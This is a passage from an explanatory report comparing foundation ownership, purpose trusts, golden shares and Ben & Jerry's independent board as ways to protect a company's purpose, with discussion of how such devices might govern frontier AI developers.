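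Some German owners have used foundations to avoid giving workers board seats. Thomsen cites research by Matthias Draheim and Günter Franke on the supermarket chains Aldi and Lidl, which divided their stores among regional partnerships that fall outside the codetermination laws. Family foundations act much like a holding company for these partnerships.

A Danish foundation is not quite a guardian in the strict sense because it receives dividends, although its directors do not. Hansmann and Thomsen found that the directors earned a fixed fee averaging about $13,600 a year, compared with $42,200 for directors of listed companies without a foundation owner. A government authority supervises the foundations and must approve changes to their charters. It can demand information and, in extreme cases, replace a board, but it cannot overrule a business decision. Private parties generally cannot sue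 a foundation's directors for mismanagement.

American founders have been less free to copy this model. Since 1969, US tax law has generally limited a private foundation and people connected with it to 20 percent of a company's voting shares, and the tax on a larger holding can eventually reach twice the value of the excess. Some founders have turned to trusts instead.

### How a trust can serve a purpose instead of a person

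In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property and must use it for the benefit of someone else, called the beneficiary. The beneficiary can sue if the trustee steals or neglects the property. A purpose trust has no beneficiary, so it needs another way to hold the trustee to account.

English courts traditionally refused to recognise most such trusts for this reason. *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, published by ITPA, an association of tax planners, describes a trust fund meant to promote good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court declared it void, partly because nobody could enforce it. Charitable trusts do not have this problem because a public official can enforce them. In the United States, that official is usually a state's attorney general.

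The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows a trust to serve any declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve, without an identifiable beneficiary. The founder can name someone in the trust document to enforce it, and a court can appoint another person if the one named is missing or unwilling. An older version of a neighbouring section also lets the founder sue and choose others who may sue, including people not yet born.

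The purpose is hard to change. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) forbids altering or removing it except as the code provides, for example when the purpose has become unlawful. A later revision of Delaware's purpose trust law, which CounselStack reproduces, adds that people who receive money from the trust do not become beneficiaries merely by receiving it, unless the trust document says otherwise.

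Oversight of the trustees then depends on the enforcer, who, unlike a beneficiary, may have no personal stake in watching them. The founder can appoint a friend, and if that friend never goes to court, the trustees are almost as free as they would be without an enforcer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the same legal form.

Business owners use purpose trusts mainly to arrange their succession. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that these trusts appeal to owners because the people who make business decisions do not gain directly from higher profits, so they can consider employees, customers and the company's long-term health. The model statute that many states follow contains restrictions that hinder this use, and Oregon passed its own law for "stewardship trusts" in 2019.

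The best-known example is Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company. In September 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, divided its shares between two new bodies. Fortune (2022) reported that the Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, about 2 percent of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage, received the nonvoting shares, which made up the other 98 percent and were worth around $3 billion. Patagonia pays the Collective an annual dividend from the cash it does not reinvest. The trust approves appointments to the company's board and changes to its charter.

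Fast Company Middle East also reports that an independent "Protector" can monitor the trust and enforce its purpose, and that the trust could remove the chief executive if the company's board failed to act against abuse. The company says the trust can never sell its shares.

Members of the Chouinard family and their closest advisers oversee the trust. A week after the transfer, Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinards had given away profits and kept control. This is accurate, but a guardian is supposed to have control and no profits. Succession is the weaker point in the design. While Chouinard and his advisers are in charge, the trust will probably be run as he wants, so its legal provisions won't be tested much until people who never worked with him run it.

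### Profits, growth and survival

Foundation-owned companies in Denmark have been about as profitable as other companies. Hansmann and Thomsen compare return on equity, which is annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital. From 1982 to 1992, it averaged 11.4 percent at large companies with foundation owners, 11.3 percent at family companies and 10.9 percent at companies with many small investors. From 2003 to 2008, 109 foundation-owned companies averaged 11.1 percent and listed Danish companies 12.7 percent. None of these differences is statistically significant.

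The comparison probably somewhat overstates how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the figures, while foundations refuse to sell theirs. A company short of capital may also take up only its best projects, which raises its average return but not its total profit. Foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets than others among large companies, but less among small ones.

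The clearest drawback is slower growth. Thomsen reports that from 2000 to 2012, sales at Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8 percent a year, against 6.7 percent at other companies. Foundations dislike issuing shares that would dilute their control, and they dislike borrowing to buy other companies.

Foundation-owned companies seem to be more stable than others. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with roughly 50,000 other companies from 2003 to 2012. A foundation-owned company had a 30 percent chance of lasting beyond 40 years, versus 10 percent for other companies.

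Most of that gap could come from founders setting up foundations only after their companies have survived. Suppose 100 entrepreneurs start companies and 60 of the companies fail within 30 years, leaving 40 founders with a company to give away. If ten of them then transfer their companies to foundations, all ten foundation-owned companies will have survived 30 years before the foundations owned them.

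To exclude early failures, Thomsen and colleagues looked separately at companies that had already reached the age of 30. By age 60, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison still doesn't account for founders' choices, since a founder who expects a company to last has more reason to set up a foundation to own it.

The measure of survival also counts many companies as gone when another company buys and absorbs them. A company whose foundation never sells it will therefore appear to survive well even if it is mediocre. The difference in yearly disappearance rates between foundation-owned companies and family companies, whose owners are also reluctant to sell, was too small to rule out chance.

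### Debt and managers

Foundation-owned companies borrow less than other companies. Shareholders' capital funded an average of 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry and profits, Thomsen and colleagues found a gap of 11 percentage points, or 6 when they compared foundation-owned companies only with family companies. A company with this much shareholders' capital can survive a bad year without a bank's help.

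Managers at foundation-owned companies also stay longer. With the number of managers held equal, a foundation-owned company lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than other companies, or roughly one fewer every 14 years. Foundations' patience with managers seems to depend on profits, because the difference vanished after a year of losses, although this pattern was not clear among large companies.

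Thomsen and colleagues found less support for the idea that foundation-owned companies invest more for the long run. On an index of long-term investment, these companies scored about the same as family companies, and the larger ones scored slightly below other large companies. The index measures research spending poorly because many unlisted companies do not report it.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund this research. The original article did not mention the funding. That does not make the numbers wrong, and several of them are unflattering to foundations. But Thomsen took part in most of the Danish studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

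### Is it the foundation or the founder?

Following companies through a change of owner is the most direct way to separate a foundation's effect from the quality of the company it receives. Thomsen describes a study he did with Johan Kuhn that tracked companies before and after they came under a foundation's control and compared them with similar companies that did not. Performance did not change significantly relative to the comparison group. This suggests that foundations do not make companies more profitable, and that handing control to people with no profit motive does not ruin them.

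The evidence from Danish banks is less favorable. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations, so these foundations arose from legislation rather than an entrepreneur's decision. Of the 17 associations that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for not monitoring the banks.

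Hansmann and Thomsen think the failures may have happened because the banks' foundations lacked a founder. Directors who see themselves as heirs to a famous entrepreneur may work hard to protect what that person built, even for modest pay. Another, more mundane explanation is that the law required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's own board, so they were supervising themselves.

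Some banks without owners did well. Thomsen cites a study by Øyvind Bøhren and Morten Josefsen of Norwegian savings banks from 1985 to 2002, in which banks without shareholders earned 0.88 percent on their assets, compared with 0.32 percent for commercial banks. The savings banks had been more cautious before the banking crisis of 1988–1992.

German results are less favourable to foundations. Draheim and Franke matched foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry and found that the foundation-owned companies had a significantly lower return on equity, perhaps partly because they had more employees and less debt. Ann-Kristin Achleitner and colleagues studied share prices when listed companies announced changes in a foundation's stake. Prices did not fall significantly after 30 announcements that a foundation would increase its holding, but they rose after 22 announcements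 of a reduction, so investors apparently saw some value in weakening a foundation's control.

### Does anyone outside the company benefit?

Profit and survival are weak evidence of whether a foundation makes a company more careful with other people. The closest evidence comes from *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings. They kept up their environmental and social work during the financial crisis, when cutting it would have saved money, and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement.

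Thomsen also reports that foundation-owned companies tend to pay employees well and dismiss them less often. Both findings fit the hope that owners without a profit motive let companies pursue other aims. But ratings depend partly on what companies promise and publish, and founders with a social conscience may be more likely both to run responsible companies and to leave them to foundations. None of these studies measured how often a foundation had made its company give up a profitable product because the product was harmful.

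### How close should the guardian stand?

Some foundations are barely separate from the companies they control. The same people sit on both boards, meet in the same office, and switch from company to foundation business during a single meeting. Other foundations have their own directors, staff and address. Hansmann and Thomsen used these differences to study whether companies do better when their foundations are more separate from them.

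They gave 110 Danish foundations one point for each of five features: no more than two of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board, it had a separate address, it controlled more than one company, it had a general charitable purpose, and outsiders also owned shares in the company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5 percent.

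The pattern for shared directors was not a straight line:

| Share of the foundation's board from the company | Average return on assets |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 9.4% |
| A quarter to a half | 4.5% |
| All | 4.0% |

The best group had one company director on a typical six-member foundation board. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep a foundation informed while still letting it judge the managers. A foundation with none may not know enough. The group with none made up only 7 percent of the observations, so its low figure could be misleading.

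It is hard to tell whether distance makes companies more profitable, because profitable companies can more easily afford a separate office for their foundation or list their shares. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself in other years, the effect of distance nearly disappeared. That test was weak, however, because foundations barely changed their structures over the period.

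To see whether distance or high profits came first, they scored as many of the foundations as they could for 1998. Distance in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict greater distance later. This favours the view that distance helps, though they acknowledge that a single year's profit is a noisy measure. Changes of chief executive are a plausible mechanism. Each extra point on the distance scale multiplied the odds of such a change by about 1.6, and the link appeared stronger when profits were low.

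The result suggests that a guardian can be both independent and well informed if a few people sit on both its board and the company's. But the study measured success by profit. Directors who are more independent of a company may be better at dismissing weak managers without being any more willing to refuse a profitable but harmful plan.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation openly used its control over Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The company had changed its chief executive that summer to try to revive Wegovy sales. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* reports that the board then wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the Foundation wanted a much more extensive change to the board.

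Novo Nordisk's board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could not agree, and on 21 October 2025 the company announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Fortune (2025) described the disagreement as a dispute over the pace of change. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed replacements the same day, and shareholders elected the new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

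The four directors elected by employees stayed, as did Kasim Kutay, the head of Novo Holdings, which manages the Foundation's investments. The Foundation could remove the independent directors but had no say over the employees' seats.

The Foundation therefore had real power, and used it to push the company harder in a commercial direction. BioSpace reported that the new board would support the new chief executive's massive restructuring plan, and that the Foundation had called for more aggressive changes to revive the company's fortunes. The outgoing board had been more cautious. The Foundation's push was consistent with the model, since Danish foundations commonly exist primarily to make their companies succeed.

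The outcome also reduced the distance between the two bodies. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, already chaired the Foundation and now chairs both boards. One shared director would barely change the distance on Hansmann and Thomsen's scale, but this one leads both the company's board and the body that is supposed to judge it.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for poor children and orphans in Pennsylvania, has long held most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. In July 2002 its trustees announced a plan to sell that controlling stake. They wanted to spread the trust's money over more investments so that the school would suffer less if Hershey did badly.

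The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30, a rise of 25 percent. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the local community, and obtained a court order that temporarily blocked it. The trustees then abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65.00. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these price movements to measure what the trust's control cost shareholders. They estimated that stopping the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and argued that society as a whole was worse off.

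Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was one incident at one company. Over the four years around it, Hershey's shares did much better than the industry and the Dow Jones index. The two findings are compatible, because a company can be well run and still be worth more to a particular buyer, who might save money by combining factories. Some of that saving could come out of the wages of people in the town, whose losses do not appear in the share price. The step from shareholders' losses to society's losses is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

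It is also not clear that the trustees were betraying their founder. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which is very critical of the attorney general, points out that Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once and meant his wealth chiefly for the children. On that reading, the trustees were doing their job, because they had a duty to the school and the company was its largest asset.

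Hershey's trustees were willing to sell the company when that seemed to serve their purpose, and a state official protected the jobs. Novo Nordisk's foundation kept its company and pressed it to recover faster. Neither the trustees nor the foundation was restraining commercial aims, and they acted differently mostly because they were there to protect different things. A controlling body that must prevent harm to the public needs that duty written into its founding document, because a duty to run a charity well can be a reason to accept the highest offer.

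### Why an AI developer is a harder case

The Danish model suits companies that can pay for their own growth. Thomsen and colleagues doubt that it would work everywhere, since it needs a solid base of shareholders' capital and enough cash flow to finance much of a company's expansion. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) similarly notes that a foundation-owned company that cannot sell shares to the public may run short of capital and grow more slowly. Danish foundation-owned companies could manage with growth of 4.8 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in a single quarter of 2026, and a frontier developer that chose the Danish pace would soon fall behind its competitors.

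Share classes solve part of this problem. Thomsen reports that institutional investors had for decades refused to buy new issues of shares with few votes. But Anthropic's record listing, with the LTBT electing most of the board, suggests that they will accept unusual terms if they want to invest in a company badly enough. Investors can still attach conditions to their money, though, and a frontier developer has to raise money far more often than a company that funds itself from earnings.

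The founders' position differs too. Most Danish industrial foundations received their shares from owners who died long ago and whose companies were already successful. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their guardians early, while the business was still unproven, and some of them still run the companies. They know the guardians personally and can propose changes to the arrangement.

The Danish evidence also has a gap for ownership structures like those of the AI companies. Every one of the 110 foundations in Hansmann and Thomsen's study owned part of its company's capital, and in more than half the observations it owned all of it. Such a foundation loses money when its company does badly, so its directors have a reason to monitor the company even though their own pay is fixed. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake would put it near the bottom of the study's range. The LTBT has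 no economic stake, and the study includes no company controlled by a body without one.

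## What can a golden share block?

The holder of a golden share usually has no economic stake in the company and far less control than a foundation that elects the board. The holder can only veto certain decisions, so others can keep running and financing the company much as before, which is a large part of the share's appeal.

### One share and a list

Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares and one golden share. Its charter requires the golden shareholder's written consent for a merger, a move abroad or a change of purpose. If the board proposes a merger and the owners of 99 million shares vote for it, the golden shareholder can still block it by refusing consent. But the golden shareholder cannot propose a different merger, dismiss the chief executive who negotiated this one, or block any other kind of decision.

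The other shareholders cannot remove the golden share's rights by amending the charter on their own, because Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on amendments that would damage its rights. A merger can eliminate the class without that vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so a careful drafter includes mergers among the actions the golden share can block.

Golden shares held by governments have often also carried the right to appoint a director or two. OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's Class T shares give their holders much more power to choose directors.

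### From British privatisation to the European court

Golden shares became common when Margaret Thatcher's government sold Britain's utilities, telecommunications and defence companies in the 1980s. The government often kept a single share that let it veto takeovers or changes in a company's structure, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026), a briefing from the European research institute ECGI. France, Italy, Spain and others adopted their own versions.

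There is good evidence that these golden shares stopped takeovers. In British water and electricity companies, they capped any one shareholder's votes at 15 percent, so a bidder could buy most of the company and still not control it. After the caps expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years. Shareholders earned large premiums on those sales, which gives some idea of how much the golden shares had been costing them.

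The European Court of Justice objected to golden shares because they discourage investment from other EU countries. Investors who cannot gain influence in proportion to their money have less reason to buy, even if the government never uses its veto. The Court accepts a golden share only if it serves an important public interest, treats investors equally, and goes no further than necessary. In 2002 it accepted Belgian golden shares in energy companies, which protected the country's energy supply, were limited in scope, and let courts review the government's decisions. It rejected the British government's share in the airport operator BAA. ECGI counts 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013, in which only two arrangements survived.

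Some of these cases involved no special share. *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* (Papadopoulos, 2019) points out that lawyers also use "golden share" for laws that favor the state as a shareholder. The Volkswagen Act was one such law. German company law requires a 75 percent majority for certain major resolutions, but the Act raised this to 80 percent at Volkswagen, where the state of Lower Saxony held about a fifth of the shares. The Act also capped every shareholder's votes at 20 percent and let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two supervisory board members as long as they held any shares.

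Germany defended the Volkswagen Act as a protection for workers and small shareholders. The European Court of Justice replied that Germany had not explained why protecting them required these particular powers (*The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital*, press release, 2007). Germany then dropped the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80 percent rule. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013, so Lower Saxony can still block major resolutions.

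Governments gave up their golden shares more readily when they had another way to protect the same interest. ECGI cites research by Benjamin Werner, who found that Britain could rely on its water and electricity regulators, and France on its screening of foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no such alternative and resisted giving up their shares for years. A golden share may therefore matter most in an industry with weak regulation.

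### The president's share in U.S. Steel

The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, had offered to buy U.S. Steel for about 40 percent more than its market price. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump reopened the case and approved it with conditions. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, and the government received a golden share, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a commentary in the Harvard Law Review.

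The law firm Cravath, citing media reports, describes it as one share of Class G stock, "G" for gold, which pays nothing and which the government cannot sell. It carries the right to appoint one director. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* list decisions that need the president's consent. Without it, U.S. Steel may not:

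- reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home abroad
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close plants before specified dates
- merge, or make a significant purchase of a competing American business

Under the charter, any action the company takes on these matters without consent is void. The power belongs to Trump personally while he is president and then passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. However, a White House official said future presidents could also hold the veto themselves, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent powers to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director (*Letter From the President to United States Steel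 Corporation*, 2025).

By then the government had already used its position. In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 employees. The company soon reversed the decision. According to Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, the White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The holder of a veto may rarely need to use it formally if everyone expects a court to uphold it.

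Other governments' golden shares carry different powers. In 2025, the shipbuilder Austal offered the Australian government a golden share over its defence subsidiary. ECGI reports that the share includes rights to information and an option to buy if control of the company changes. The information rights matter because a veto holder without them depends on the company to disclose that a decision it can veto is coming.

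In China, state-backed investors have taken stakes of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of internet companies. These stakes can bring a board seat and influence over content, which such a small holding would not normally give. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and took one of the subsidiary's three board seats. ECGI dates the government's golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent to 2023 and suggests they may be only the visible part of a wider network of influence. The Chinese state has many other ways to put pressure on a company, so the effect of these shares is hard to measure.

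### Vetoes in private hands

The European rulings concern privileges that governments created for themselves, but a company's founders can also give a veto to a private body. Some do so under a model called steward ownership, in which the people who run the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell them for personal gain, and profits mainly serve the company's purpose. A foundation holds a veto share, typically with 1 percent of the votes, and uses it only to block a sale of control or a change to these rules.

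The German search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work, adopted this model in 2018. Its two owners gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it, and the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership, received the veto.

The foundation only has to recognise a sale or a rewritten charter and refuse to sign, which takes no expertise in search engines. But it has no say if Ecosia's managers neglect the company's purpose through ordinary business decisions.

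### A golden share for the public

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposed a private golden share for AI developers. The paper is mainly about whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download and modify. Supporters argue that publication spreads control over AI more widely. Seger and colleagues respond that it gives the general public little influence over how companies and governments make decisions about AI, and they suggest more direct ways to give the public that influence.

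Seger and colleagues describe a scheme in which a purpose trust would hold a golden share in the developer, and a committee representing the public would govern the trust. Stakeholders could elect the committee's members, or they could be chosen by sortition, a lottery weighted so that the group resembles the population. Seger and colleagues also describe a scheme they think companies might accept more easily, in which a group chosen by lottery elects members of an oversight board from a list of nominees.

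The proposal defines a golden share as one "able to outvote all other shares", which is much stronger than a veto. The holder could presumably replace the whole board. The proposal is only one sentence long and does not specify which decisions the committee would make, so its effect would depend heavily on the drafting.

A lottery works well for choosing the guardian, since no manager, investor or president can pick a friend. Keeping the people chosen well informed would be harder. A nurse and a bus driver asked to judge whether a new model could help with biological weapons would need paid time, technical staff, and access to the company's test results. Whoever wrote their briefings would have great influence over them. Seger and colleagues cite public consultations by Meta and a grant program at OpenAI as precedents, but these only produced advice for the companies and didn't give anyone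 a veto.

### Five decisions at an AI developer

A typical golden share in a company that trains frontier models would let the holder veto a sale of the company or changes to its charter.

| Decision | Would the share catch it? | What the list would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Yes | Nothing more |
| Change of purpose | Yes, if it requires a charter amendment | A veto over major new activities |
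| Release of a model | No | A veto over releases and access to test results |
| A larger training run | No | Consent above a set amount of computing power |
| A cut in safety staff | No | A guaranteed minimum of staff or spending |

Even a deal that amounts to a sale can fall outside a golden share's veto. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer and public benefit corporation, and paid to license its models. Because Inflection remained a separate company, a veto over mergers would not have applied, although a veto over licensing its main models might have.

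A company can also keep the purpose in its charter but stop taking it seriously. If the charter promises AI that benefits humanity, almost any profitable product will fit that description. The veto protects the charter's wording, which is still useful to anyone who later wants to hold the directors to it.

The other three decisions are part of an AI developer's ordinary business, which privatisation-era golden shares largely left to managers. A list of vetoes can be more intrusive, as in U.S. Steel's charter. Its veto over closing plants covers an operational decision, and its ban on reducing the promised investment could serve as a model for a minimum safety budget. Even then, a company could move its best safety researchers to product work while keeping the same number of people on the safety team's payroll.

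A right to block model releases and training runs would be the most valuable addition to a golden share and the hardest to operate. Developers release models often, and each decision depends on technical evidence that may be only days old. The definitions of a release and a training run also matter, because a company might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or divide one large training run into several that each stay below the size that requires consent. A holder who has to settle such questions every few weeks needs a permanent staff and begins to resemble a safety board.

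A company can also cause harm by failing to act, and the holder of a golden share cannot order it to retest a model, withdraw one already in use, or hire more security engineers. A veto suited the government at U.S. Steel because it wanted plants to stay open. But an AI developer's normal business includes training more capable models, and a veto stops that only if the share's terms list each new step as a separate decision that needs the holder's consent.

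### When the holder is a government

Recent American proposals would go beyond a single share. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Wu (2026) notes in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that the bill also covers chip manufacturers.

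Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks in July about OpenAI's later proposal to give the government a smaller stake, 5 percent of the company, with the aim that other laboratories would do the same. On its own, 5 percent of the votes could block almost nothing. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, applies the term "golden share" to such partial stakes, but they are nearly the reverse of one because they give the government a financial interest and not necessarily a veto.

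That money could make the government a worse overseer. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* compares the Sanders bill with Norway's public fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. The post argues that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. A share without economic value, like the one in U.S. Steel, avoids this problem.

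A government could use its golden share veto for unrelated ends. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* predicts that government board members would pursue other political aims through the companies. A president could do the same with a veto, for example by delaying consent to an AI developer's merger until the company dropped a policy he disliked. If the government does not have to explain its decisions, outsiders might never learn the reason for the delay.

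Granite City is weak evidence of abuse, because plant closures were on the list of actions the golden share could block and the agreement was meant to preserve American steel production. It does show that a government may use a golden share to keep operations running. A similar clause barring an AI developer from idling its main products would let a president keep a model in service after the company's own safety staff wanted to withdraw it. A government that sees AI as a race with China might use the clause that way.

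The Harvard commentary defends the U.S. Steel share as more flexible than fixed rules, since the company can argue its case each time, and notes that the company agreed to it. That agreement was only partly voluntary, because the company would otherwise have lost the merger. According to the commentary, courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, though they can hear constitutional challenges and may review the terms of an agreement. The legal power behind the share covers foreign acquisitions, so the government could not use it to demand a similar share in an American-owned AI developer that was not selling to a foreign buyer.

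The Belgian golden share that was upheld in Europe suggests a safer design, with a narrow purpose and a court that can check each refusal against it. An agency could hold the share instead of the president and give written reasons for its decisions. These limits would make misuse harder, but they would also give the company grounds to sue whenever the agency refused a release, and a judge would then have to decide how dangerous the model was.

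## Can an independent board protect a company's purpose against its owner?

In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker with a long record of progressive activism. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board with powers over the company's social mission and brand, and it could not appoint or dismiss most of the board's members. The board had more power than a golden share gives, because it could also make some decisions itself. The arrangement lasted 25 years, until a new owner changed the rules on who could serve on the board and all the independent directors left.

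The most detailed account is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) by Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, who treat the case as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

### What the contract gave the board

Unilever owned every share in the company but filled only two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. An independent director could lose a seat only if a majority of the nine requested it, so Unilever could not vote any of them out.

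The board had only the powers that the contract listed:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility but had to work with the chief executive |
| Licences and other uses of the brand name | The board could stop the chief executive if a majority reasonably found the use inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board divided up the company's annual contributions |
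| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finances, operations and staff | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Anything not listed | Unilever |

The brand veto applied to the chief executive's actions, and the contract did not clearly extend it to Unilever's own actions. Under another clause, Unilever could not prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations, but the wording left much open to dispute.

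For two decades both sides kept their arguments private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by the board's account, Unilever gave way. So the board may have influenced even decisions that were formally Unilever's to make, at least while both sides wanted to avoid a public fight.

### The decision to stop sales in the West Bank

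Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has controlled since 1967. In May 2021 the board concluded that sales in the West Bank were inconsistent with the brand's integrity. On 19 July the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The employees who ran the website reported to the chief executive, so the directors could not correct the announcement there and had to send a separate statement to NBC News.

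Fried and Reiter doubt that the company could have left the West Bank while staying in Israel, because Israeli law forbids sellers from discriminating by location. They also infer that the directors would have preferred to leave Israel altogether, although the board's finding in May mentioned only the West Bank.

The reaction fell mostly on Unilever. American politicians from both parties criticised the decision, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Zinger sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later.

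It is unclear how much the decision cost Unilever's investors. The shares fell by up to 6 percent in July 2021, a loss of almost $10 billion, but Unilever had published disappointing results at about the same time. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but many other things could have moved the price in that time. Jope had also failed to buy the drug maker GSK's consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute was at most one reason for his departure.

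### How Unilever got around the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee who had depended on Ben & Jerry's to renew his license. Unilever gave him ownership of everything he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, including the brand's Hebrew name.

The board sued on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. The two sides settled that December, so no court gave a final ruling on whether Unilever had broken the contract. Unilever did agree to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers.

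These promises led to new disputes. Unilever refused to fund the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. That November the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza. The board later added a complaint that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the trustees were resisting its auditors.

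### How a new owner removed the directors

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the bylaws rather than dismissing the independent directors. A new nine-year term limit counted past service, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

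The directors challenged these changes in court, but the contract gave them few grounds for doing so. On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel (2026) in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He held that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments that Unilever missed.

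The founders had negotiated carefully over who could appoint and remove the directors, but paid less attention to who could enforce the agreement, which was a serious gap in the design. In practice, the directors' protection depended on the owner not wanting to test it.

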